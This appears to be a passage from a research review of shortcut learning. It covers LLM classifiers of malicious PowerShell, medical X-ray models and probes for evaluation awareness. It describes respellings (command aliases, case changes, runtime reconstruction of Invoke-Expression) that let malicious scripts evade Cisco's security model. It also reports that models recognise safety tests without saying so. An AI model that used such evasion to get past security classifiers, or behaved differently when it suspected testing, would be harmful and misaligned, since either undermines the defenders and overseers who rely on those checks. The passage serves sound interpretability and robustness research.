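The figures also do not measure how well the released detectors generalise, because Fomin had no control over their training data and could not hold out a dataset. The perfect scores for secret extraction are particularly hard to interpret. Every prompt in that category began with the same message, which told the model to guard a password, and the pool had no harmless prompts from the same source. A detector could therefore score 100% by reacting to that message alone. Running the detectors on harmless conversations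 that begin with the same message would test this.

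## Language models that judge code by familiar commands and patterns

Language models can judge program code as well as prompts. They are often used on scripts written in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. Administrators use PowerShell to manage computers and attackers use it to download and run malware, so the same commands appear in harmless and malicious scripts. The evidence of a script's behaviour is what its commands do, not how they are spelled, because PowerShell usually allows several ways to write the same instruction. A classifier that relies on the usual spelling is using a shortcut, and an attacker can evade it by respelling commands without changing what the script does.

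In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) found this weakness in Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model that Cisco trained on cybersecurity text and released. Fetterman compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta. Both have about 8 billion parameters. The Cisco model was slightly more accurate on ordinary scripts, but it missed 19 of 153 rewritten malicious scripts, while Llama missed none.

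### How close the model is to use

Cisco released the model in August 2025 for anyone to download. At the time, it described pilots in which the model classified security alerts for Cisco's incident response team and in Cisco XDR, a product for detecting and investigating attacks. According to Cisco, a later custom-tuned version, 1.1, writes alert summaries in Splunk Enterprise Security, which companies use to monitor their networks. Cisco also used version 1.1 to analyse incidents at Black Hat Europe, a security conference.

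None of these accounts describes the model deciding whether a PowerShell script is malicious. Foundation AI's model card, *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct*, also advises against making security decisions without human review. So the model has been released and a closely related model is deployed, but the script classifier in the study is a research setup.

The task is realistic. Splunk's *Defending at Machine-Speed* describes language models tagging PowerShell activity before an analyst reviews it, so a malicious script that the model misses might get less attention. Fetterman tested an older Llama model on this job. It caught nearly every malicious script, but only 78% of the scripts it flagged were malicious. A much smaller model that Fetterman trained just for this task was 99% accurate and far faster, so a developer who only needs to sort scripts has little reason to use an 8-billion-parameter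 model.

### Pairs that share a suspicious command

Fetterman started with 2,556 labelled scripts and paired harmless ones with malicious ones that contained the same suspicious command, controlling for length. The pairs fall into seven families, named after commands and options that download files, run text as code or decode hidden data. Since both scripts in a pair contain the command, a classifier cannot tell them apart by its presence alone.

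Of 380 candidate pairs, Fetterman kept the 293 in which the model classified both scripts correctly. This makes the interventions easier to interpret, but the circuit describes only how the model reaches right answers. The pairs came from 456 different scripts, so some scripts appear more than once and the 293 results are not independent.

The two scripts in a pair can also have different authors, layouts and web addresses, so patching between them does not isolate malicious intent.

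### From an early head to four later ones

Fetterman looked for candidate heads by checking which ones attended to suspicious commands and web addresses, and by disabling heads to see whether the malicious verdict weakened. Fetterman also measured how far each head pushed the activations along a "malicious direction", the direction from the network's representation of harmless scripts to its representation of malicious ones.

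The search led to a route from head 11 in layer 0 to a group of heads in layer 12. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero, and the model has 32 layers.) The strongest group in layer 12 was heads 4, 5, 15 and 28. Fetterman measured how patching affected the margin, the logit difference between "malicious" and "benign". Patching these four heads cut the average margin on malicious scripts by 81%, from 4.71 to about 0.89. Patching the route from head 11 through three of the layer 12 heads cut it to about 1.10. But each patch changed the verdict on only 87 of the 293 pairs (30%).

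Both figures can be right because a verdict changes only when the margin falls below zero. Suppose three scripts have margins of 8, 4 and 2, and a patch lowers them to 3, 0.5 and −1. The average margin falls from 4.67 to 0.83, but only the third script's verdict changes.

The results for each family suggest that something like this happened. The table shows the effect of patching the four late heads.

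| Command family | Pairs | Average fall in margin | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DownloadFile | 146 | 5.05 | 16% |
| DownloadString | 43 | 4.12 | 51% |
| FromBase64String | 35 | 1.29 | 34% |
| IEX | 25 | 3.48 | 44% |
| Invoke-WebRequest | 19 | 1.86 | 47% |
| Invoke-Expression | 18 | 1.66 | 56% |
| -EncodedCommand | 7 | 1.27 | 0% |

The DownloadFile family accounts for half of the pairs. Its margins fell the most, but few of its verdicts changed, probably because most of its scripts started with large margins. In the other six families, margins fell by an average of only 2.6 points, but 44% of verdicts changed. The four heads therefore provide most of the model's average confidence, but without them the model still classifies most scripts as "malicious".

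The patches Fetterman reports lower the malicious margin, as one would expect if harmless activations replaced malicious ones. This is closer to a test of necessity than to the test of sufficiency Fetterman describes. Ablating the four heads, Fetterman's main test of necessity, lowered the margin by 1.89 points on average, about half as much as patching them. Fetterman doesn't report the same interventions on randomly chosen heads. There is good evidence that these heads contribute to the verdict, but it is less clear that they would be enough to produce it.

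### A route that both models share

Fetterman concludes that security training did not create this route. In Llama, the same early head stood out in 14 of the 18 pairs used for discovery, and layer 12 was again the most important late layer. The strongest late head was head 15 in the Cisco model and head 28 in Llama, where the signal was also spread over more heads. On a subset of 74 pairs, patching a compact route changed 24 verdicts in the Cisco model and 11 in Llama. Patching a broader group of heads changed about 25 in the Cisco model and 36 in Llama.

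The matching head numbers are good evidence that the heads have a common origin, because both models descend from the same weights. They would not be evidence of this if the two networks had been trained separately from random starting points. Earlier work also makes inheritance plausible. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found that a circuit for keeping track of objects in a text survived in three fine-tuned models and kept its function. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed a circuit's connections mostly in the middle layers and left the early layers nearly untouched.

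Fetterman calls Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the Cisco model's base, but the two models were developed separately from Llama 3.1-8B. Meta made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training Llama 3.1-8B to follow instructions. For the Cisco model, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues first continued training Llama 3.1-8B on about 5 billion tokens of cybersecurity text (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, 2025). Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues then trained the result to follow instructions (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, 2025).

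The shared route probably came from the parent, which Fetterman did not examine. The difference between the siblings could come from the security text, from Cisco's instruction training, or from something in Meta's instruction training that made Llama more robust. Running the same tests on the parent and on Cisco's intermediate model would help separate these explanations.

Fetterman attributes the difference to training data in which certain commands often accompany malicious code. This explanation is plausible, but the study does not examine that data. Cisco says nobody tuned the model specifically to classify PowerShell, and Kassianik and colleagues say they did not design it for coding tasks.

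### Rewriting scripts without changing what they do

To test robustness, Fetterman took malicious scripts that the model had classified correctly and rewrote them in three ways. Direct rewrites replace a command with a built-in short name or call it indirectly. Reconstructive rewrites assemble a command or a piece of text while the script runs, so its usual form no longer appears in the file. Case changes alter only capitalization, which PowerShell ignores in command names. Fetterman checked from its text, without running it, that each new script was valid and kept the same web addresses, file names and arguments.

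| Kind of rewrite | Missed by the Cisco model | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Reconstructive | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| Case changes | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

The Cisco model handled most rewrites well, and a few techniques accounted for most of its misses. It missed all four scripts in which a short name replaced Invoke-WebRequest, a command that fetches content from the web. It also missed all four that used one particular way of reconstructing Invoke-Expression, a command that runs text as code. Most of its misses on scripts with changed letter case involved Invoke-Expression or its short form, IEX.

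Most of these groups held only four scripts. A technique that fools the model half the time would still fool it on all four scripts in one test out of 16. The results show that the weaknesses exist, but they are not good estimates of how often each technique works, and Fetterman does not present them as such.

Llama's perfect record may also be partly due to a greater tendency to call scripts malicious. On 74 pairs of scripts, the Cisco model classified all 148 correctly, while Llama was 95.3% accurate because it labeled seven harmless scripts malicious. Llama also had a larger average margin on malicious scripts, 8.15 against 3.75, so a rewrite would have to shift its score more to change its verdict. A fairer comparison would set both models to the same false-alarm rate and rewrite harmless scripts as well as malicious ones.

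Some of Llama's apparent robustness could be ordinary caution, which might change the explanation. The Cisco model's misses would still matter, because it scored perfectly on the 74 original pairs and a developer could not have learned about the misses from that score.

Changing the prompt fixed some misses but introduced others. When Fetterman told the Cisco model to judge a script by its overall purpose rather than by individual constructs, it caught all four scripts that used the short name for Invoke-WebRequest. But it missed 12 of the 43 case changes that did not involve IEX, up from 5.

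### Evidence that survives but is outweighed

On the missed scripts, the late heads in layer 12 still contributed evidence that the script was malicious, but by the start of layer 13 the residual stream pointed towards "benign". Fetterman describes this as a reversal of the signal and attributes it to the MLP layers, rather than to the early head failing to respond because a rewrite hid the command.

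Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the total can change sign even if the heads' contribution stays the same. Suppose the heads contribute 3 points towards "malicious" on the original script and the MLP layers contribute 1, for a total of 4. If the heads still contribute 3 on the rewritten script but the MLP layers now contribute −5, the total is −2.

In this example, the opposing signal outweighs the heads' evidence without reversing it. That is probably also a better description of the real network than Cisco's, which says that later parts of the model reinterpret the heads' signal. For the missed reconstructions of Invoke-Expression, Fetterman traces the opposing signal to MLP layers 0 to 12 as a group, and no single layer explains it. Of these MLPs, only the one in layer 12 runs after the layer-12 heads, so much of the opposing signal probably forms before those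 heads produce their output.

Two observations suggest that this behaviour is specific to the Cisco model. On the same rewritten scripts, Llama's residual stream still pointed towards "malicious" at the start of layer 13. The two models also split text into the same tokens, so the difference must arise in what they compute from those tokens. However, the detailed evidence comes from only a handful of missed scripts, and Fetterman leaves the question of how the MLP layers build up their effect to future work. A direct test would be to run the Cisco model on a missed script, replace its MLP outputs with Llama's one layer at a time, and see whether the malicious verdict returns.

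If the explanation is right, training on rewritten scripts might be enough to stop the MLP layers from overriding evidence that the model already computes.

### A sign test for risky commands

Fetterman also proposes a test for finding vulnerable commands before anyone rewrites a script. In each malicious script, the test replaces the representations of the command's tokens with the average over the model's whole vocabulary, then measures how the margin changes. If the margin falls, the command was pushing the model towards "malicious", and if it rises, towards "benign". The test flags a family if the margin falls in the original model and rises in the fine-tuned one.

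Only Invoke-WebRequest met this condition. Removing the command lowered Llama's margin by an average of 1.60 but raised the Cisco model's by an average of 1.13, with a rise on 14 of the 19 scripts. The Cisco model also missed all four scripts in this family that used the command's short name.

The match is less convincing than it looks, because the test result taken literally predicts the opposite. If the full command pushes the Cisco model towards "benign", replacing it with a shorter name should make the script look more malicious. Fetterman's explanation is that the model judges these scripts mainly by their context, such as web addresses and arguments, and that the short name also disrupts how it uses that context. This disruption would have to outweigh the effect of removing the full command. That may be true, but then the sign test shows only that the two models treat the command differently,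 and does not measure the effect that causes the misses.

The test also overlooked most of the problem. Of the 19 misses, 15 were in families that it did not flag.

| Family | Flagged by the sign test | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Invoke-WebRequest | yes | 4 |
| Invoke-Expression | no | 9 |
| IEX | no | 4 |
| FromBase64String | no | 2 |
| The other three | no | 0 |

Four of the seven families had at least one miss, so flagging a family at random would have been correct more than half the time. One correct flag in one pair of models is therefore little evidence that the test works. The absence of a flag doesn't suggest that a family is safe either, since Invoke-Expression was not flagged and had the most misses.

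Fetterman combines the sign test with a linear probe that estimates, from the activations at the start of layer 13, how much each of the four late heads contributed. The estimates correlated well with the measured contributions (0.80 to 0.87), but the probe reads a sum that already includes the heads' outputs, so we should expect some correlation. When Fetterman used the probe on Llama's activations to predict how much the Cisco model relied on its late heads for a given script, the correlation was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. Fetterman recommends using the probe to compare whole families rather than rank individual scripts.

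The simpler alternative is to rewrite some scripts and run the classifier on them. Testing the 153 rewritten scripts revealed all 19 misses and required no access to the model's activations. The sign test cannot replace this rewriting, but it could help a team decide which commands to try first, particularly if there are hundreds to choose from.

### Other models, other neurons

It is unclear how far the PowerShell circuit extends beyond the Llama family. In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons involved in detecting malicious Python packages. They tested three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless packages. Amplifying the neurons that favoured detection and suppressing those that hindered it could raise accuracy. Doing the reverse made the models give the same answer for almost every package.

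The size and consistency of these effects varied greatly between models, and each model represented malicious code differently in its MLP layers. The neurons' role is uncertain because of the collapse to a single answer. They might recognise malicious code, or they might shift the model towards one of the two labels whatever the code contains.

### Does silence mean vulnerable?

A related task is to find vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in ordinary code that an attacker could exploit. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a released model with about 2 billion parameters, does this without further training. The study used 472 C or C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, and Circuit Tracer, a tool that produces attribution graphs.

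They conclude that the model mainly relies on "safety detectors", attention heads that respond to signs of careful programming, such as a check that data will fit in the memory set aside for it. In their account, the model classifies code as vulnerable when these heads don't activate. If they are right, the model would be judging code by the absence of familiar safe patterns. An attacker could then fool it by adding irrelevant checks, and it would wrongly flag safe code written in an unfamiliar style.

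The claim comes from attention patterns. For each head, Al Atiiq and colleagues calculated

importance = (M_vul − M_safe) + 0.5 × (H_safe − H_vul)

Here M is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and H is the average entropy of its attention, which is high when spread over many tokens. The subscripts refer to vulnerable and safe functions that the model classified correctly. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The five largest scores were all negative, from −0.49 to −0.41.

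Sharp attention on safe code could result from the code's length, so it doesn't show that a head has found a safety check. In a longer function, a head has more tokens to divide its attention among, so its largest weight tends to be smaller and its entropy higher. The vulnerable functions may well have been longer. Al Atiiq and colleagues counted about 25,000 to 220,000 active units per layer on vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 on safe ones. A layer's output has only 2,304 numbers per token, so these counts appear to be totals over all the tokens, which grow with the length of the function. Al Atiiq and colleagues don't report a comparison between functions of equal length.

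The interventions are a better test. If the model classifies code as vulnerable because its safety detectors are inactive, disabling one should make it classify more safe code as vulnerable and leave its verdicts on vulnerable code mostly unchanged. The table shows the results for functions the model originally classified correctly.

| Component removed | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
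|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Disabling head 2 in layer 0, one of the five supposed safety detectors, had the opposite of the predicted effect. The model stopped recognising more than a third of the vulnerable functions but still recognised nearly all the safe ones. Al Atiiq and colleagues report no such results for the two heads they emphasise most, head 2 in layer 5 and head 6 in layer 7.

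The other rows could also mean that the model builds up evidence of a vulnerability and answers "safe" without it. The 20 neurons in layer 7 were chosen because they were more active on vulnerable code, and removing them halved detection. Al Atiiq and colleagues also suggest that layer 11 signals that a flaw is present and that the model otherwise leans towards "safe". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it finds no safe patterns.

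The percentages also imply that about 27% of the functions in this test were vulnerable, which would fit 83 vulnerable and 222 safe ones. If these were all the functions the model classified correctly, it had originally labelled about two-thirds of the 236 vulnerable functions safe. That would be strange for a classifier that labels code vulnerable when it finds no signs of safety.

When the researchers added the average activations from safe functions to the network's activations on vulnerable ones at layer 14, the most sensitive layer, more than 45% of the verdicts changed to "safe". This is compatible with the safety-detector account, but it would also happen if the added activations cancelled evidence of a vulnerability, so it does not favour either explanation. Changing verdicts from "safe" to "vulnerable" took a stronger intervention, which again suggests that the model leans towards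 "safe".

So the interventions are evidence that layers 6, 7, 10 and 11 help recognise vulnerable code, but none of them supports the claim about silent detectors. The attribution graph does not settle that claim either, because the detailed example covers only one vulnerable function. Researchers could test it more directly by removing a necessary check from a safe function, or adding an irrelevant one to a vulnerable function of the same length, and seeing whether the supposed safety heads and the verdict change as predicted.

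## Medical image classifiers that recognise hospitals and treatment devices

Medical images contain traces of the hospital, the scanner and any treatment the patient has had. A network trained to diagnose a disease can learn to rely on these traces instead of signs of the disease, much as a prompt-attack detector can learn to recognise datasets. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found several shortcuts of this kind in chest X-ray classifiers, mostly by testing the classifiers on new data and studying their errors. In 2026, two teams used SAEs to examine image networks, but neither traced a circuit.

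### Which hospital took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network was convolutional, meaning it scans an image with small learned filters. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

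That comparison makes the network's performance in Indiana look worse than it was. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, so it ranked Indiana's patients about as well as patients at either training hospital. The AUC of 0.931 came largely from comparing patients across hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

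A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two training hospitals. Heatmaps showed that it responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

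This shows that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
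|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at the two training hospitals. It did worse in Indiana whenever the training hospitals' pneumonia rates were unequal, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those figures are imprecise. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, and obtaining it required no access to the network's activations.

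### COVID-19 detectors that failed on new data

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case, in which an X-ray's source determined its label. They combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Many published detectors had used similar data. For comparison, they built a second dataset from two Spanish collections, again with the positive cases in one and the negative cases in the other.

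When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and tested them on the other, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested with stricter labels, under which an X-ray was positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

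The team used three methods to identify the shortcuts. The first, saliency maps based on a variant of integrated gradients, highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm as well as the lungs. The second was a generative network trained to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. It altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often altered the markers and image borders too.

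Finally, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of about 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Going by the reported p-values, four of these swaps had a larger effect than the markers on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. The markers clearly affected the classifier's output for this pair, but one pair is not enough to establish how much they matter in general.

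If the source determines the label, domain-adversarial training, a common repair that Fomin tried on prompts, cannot hide the source without hiding the label. Testing on data from a new source can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, and either could correlate with COVID-19.

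A related approach audits the dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with networks built to detect particular differences between positive and negative images. It reports differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The audit covers only the differences these networks can recognise.

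DeGrave and colleagues audited networks they had rebuilt themselves. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, other researchers had published instructions for making their detectors, but not the trained networks. One published detector, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, could not say whether anyone used it for patient care. DeGrave thought clinical use of these detectors was "rare or nonexistent".

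### Detecting the treatment

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist found this shortcut by looking through a released classifier's errors. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled which collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, and 80% did. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

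The reported overall AUC was 0.87. It would have been 0.91, the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, if the researchers had compared both groups with the same negative X-rays, so they probably used different negative X-rays for some of the figures. Untreated cases may also be harder to see, because doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without a drain. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may therefore not be entirely due to the shortcut.

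Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, and drains were not equally common in the two groups. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), balancing the data by drain presence left no statistically significant difference in performance between the sexes.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a low-effort way to find the problem. They grouped the positive test images by the classifier's activations just before the output, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. A person would still have to look at the images to notice what separated the groups.

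The method did not work well on a dataset of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such grouping can fail because training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so it may barely show in their activations. The alternative, dividing patients by recorded attributes, misses anything that clinical records leave out.

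Testing at a new hospital would not necessarily expose this shortcut either. Zech and colleagues point out that hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a classifier that detects drains could generalise well and still be of little clinical use. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation would miss the shortcut for the same reason. To detect it, evaluators have to include untreated patients in the test set and measure the classifier's performance on them separately.

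### A language model judges the image features

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire selected 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset, so that the presence of a drain perfectly predicted a collapsed lung. Half the X-rays showed both and half showed neither. Their research classifier was a single linear layer on top of RAD-DINO, an existing image network for chest X-rays whose weights they kept fixed.

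The team trained an SAE with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations for image patches. They kept the 120 features that best separated the collapsed lungs from the other cases in the biased training data. They used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge these features, though a person could have done this instead, as Marks and colleagues did with text. For each feature, the team gave Claude the five training X-rays that activated it most strongly, with the active patches highlighted.

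Claude scored each feature from 0 to 10. On this scale, 0 meant evidence of the disease, such as the visible edge of the collapsed lung, about 5 meant ordinary anatomy, such as ribs or the heart's border, and 10 meant an extraneous cue, such as a tube or printed text. The team used two versions of the prompt. In one, they told Claude that every collapsed lung in the training data appeared with a drain, and asked for a separate score for tubes and lines. The other did not mention drains but listed medical devices among its examples of extraneous cues.

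With a cut-off of 8, the first prompt flagged 24 features and the second flagged 38, with 18 flagged by both. Both prompts flagged features for drains crossing the chest. The more general prompt also flagged features for text, image borders and heart-monitoring electrodes.

Fel and colleagues used these features to estimate which X-rays in a separate set of 600 contained a drain, whereas SHIFT would set the features to zero. Within each diagnosis, they took the 40% of images where the flagged features were most active and the 40% where they were least active. The average difference between the two groups' activations gave a direction, v. Because they calculated v from the original activations, it can include information that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

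They then trained the linear layer with an added penalty on its use of that direction. If the layer's weights are w, the simplest version is

loss = classification error + λ(w · v)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the layer gives the drain a weight of 3 and the lung's edge a weight of 1. In training, the two always appear together, so weights of 0 and 4 would give exactly the same scores. The labels offer no reason to prefer either solution, but the penalty favours the second. The best results came from penalising eight related directions instead of one, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle.

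Without the penalty, accuracy was 33.3% in the worst of the four groups (with or without a collapsed lung, and with or without a drain). Training on balanced data raised it to 56.0%. Fel and colleagues report that the penalty matched or exceeded that accuracy in several versions of the method.

The reported results don't include a separate accuracy for collapsed lungs without drains. The worst-group accuracy is a lower limit for that group, so a classifier that matched balanced training found at least 56% of those cases. That minimum is not much better than chance. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and small differences between the repaired classifiers mean little.

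The method still needed drain labels, although the team describes it as autonomous. They chose the 600 X-rays so that drains were equally common in both diagnoses, and tuned the settings on a validation set split by drain status. A developer with such labels could have found the shortcut by comparing errors on X-rays with and without drains. The experiment does show that a language model can pick out the drain features, which would be useful if nobody suspected drains.

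Keeping RAD-DINO fixed also made the repair easier. In a separate experiment, the team trained all the layers of a bird classifier while penalising it for using the background of a photograph. The background information shifted to a new direction that the penalty did not cover. Recalculating the direction every 100 training steps largely solved this, and worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

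### Suppressing the scanner in tissue slides

*EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, August 2026) applied SAEs to images of prostate tissue. Its research classifier predicts whether a patient's cancer will return within five years of surgery. All the images came from one collection in Hamburg, so the study covers changes in how staff prepared and scanned the tissue, but not performance at a new hospital.

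The team had scanned 8,141 tissue samples on two machines, A and B. They passed the images through an existing pathology network, converted its activations into 3,840 SAE features, and trained a linear classifier on these to tell which machine had made each scan. Large positive weights indicated B and large negative weights indicated A. Removing features that indicated B worked most consistently, so the team ranked all features from most positive to most negative weight and set the top ones to zero. They then trained the relapse classifier on the remaining features, using only scans from A.

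The table shows the AUC for predicting relapse. The last four sets played no part in training.

| Test images | Original activations | All SAE features | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.692 |
| Scanner B | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.691 |
| Another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.677 |
| Thinner slices | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thicker slices | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
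| Longer staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.627 |
| Average of the last four | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.622 |

On average, the method raised the AUC on the unseen sets by less than 0.01 over the original activations, and results on thinner slices got worse. Witte and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing scanner-specific information, but their own results give several reasons to doubt this explanation.

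Changing the scanner had not hurt the original classifier, which did slightly better on scanner B than on scanner A. All four unseen sets came from scanner A, so a scanner shortcut could not explain the lower scores on them. The largest gain was on tissue from another part of the prostate, where the thickness, staining and scanner were the same as in training. Because the team removed features from the top of the list, the 340 that remained were those that pointed most strongly to scanner A.

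A simpler explanation is that a classifier with 340 features overfits less than one with 3,840. Training on 340 random features would test this. Witte and colleagues compared removing the scanner features with removing random ones, but they used a different measure, based on whether images with similar activations share an outcome or a source. Removing the scanner features improved that measure, while removing up to about 1,000 random features hardly changed it. The SAE had therefore found features linked to the scanner, but there is little sign that they caused errors.

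### When the site carries medical information

Removing traces of a hospital can also remove useful information about its patients. Pneumonia rates were 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so the odds of pneumonia differed by a factor of about 43. If the disease looked the same at both hospitals, a well-calibrated classifier serving only those two should add about 3.8 (the natural logarithm of 43) to the log-odds for a Mount Sinai patient relative to an NIH patient, but this adjustment would have no basis for patients in Indiana.

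Some of the difference between the hospitals was real. Mount Sinai's patients were 16 years older on average, and most of their X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use when a patient is too ill to travel to the radiology department. Some of it also came from the labels, because Mount Sinai's positive labels included reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A repair that removes everything linked to the hospital cannot separate the patients' condition from the labelling policy. Removing dataset directions from Fomin's prompt-attack probe lowered its performance, probably for a similar reason.

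The problem also occurs within a single hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, partly because the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. Under one of the Goodfire prompts, the judge must treat signs of a portable X-ray as extraneous. That makes sense for diagnosing a collapsed lung from its appearance, but it also discards a clue that the patient is seriously ill.

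Careful comparisons can reduce this overlap. Fel and colleagues balanced the diagnoses when they calculated the drain direction, so that it would not also point towards the disease. Witte and colleagues scanned the same tissue twice, which rules out differences between patients, but their scanner features often responded to the same tissue structures in both scans. Setting such a feature to zero removes information about both the tissue and the scanner.

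Both 2026 studies analyse features at the output of an image network and do not trace them back through its layers. This matters less for the Goodfire classifier, because the biased training affected only one linear layer, whose weights show how it uses the drain. In a network like Zech's, where every layer learned from the biased data, circuit analysis could show whether side markers, borders and image quality feed into one signal for the hospital or act separately. The paired scans from Hamburg would suit activation patching well, since only the scanner differs within each pair.

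## Probes for test awareness and lying that pick up other cues

Earlier sections mostly used linear probes to examine networks, but a probe can also learn a shortcut itself. The risk is greatest when the probe's output is hard to check, as with probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises a test or is lying.

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Developers usually look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, by counting how often the model mentions tests in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this count can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% against 11.0%), but identified more of them when the UK AI Security Institute asked afterwards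 (45.5% against 12.5%). A probe might reveal awareness that a model does not mention.

The probes below are research tools tested on released models, although one that Donnelly and colleagues examine comes from Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 4.7.

### Everything that differs between the groups

The simplest way to train such a probe is to compare the network's average activations on two groups of inputs, one with some property and one without it:

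v = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it)

The probe's score for a new activation is the dot product of that activation with v. Like a probe fitted by logistic regression, this probe can pick up any difference between the two groups.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt comes from a test and 0 if it comes from a real user. The second is 3 if the prompt has benchmark format, such as a question with lettered options, and 0 if it is casual. If every test prompt in the training data has benchmark format and every real one is casual, the averages are (1, 3) and (0, 0), so their difference v is (1, 3). A prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with v. A test prompt in benchmark format scores 10 and a casual real one scores 0, but a real prompt in benchmark format scores 9 and a casual test prompt scores only 1. If half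 the prompts in each group have benchmark format, the averages are (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), so v is (1, 0) and format no longer affects the score.

### The claim that safety tests look like tests

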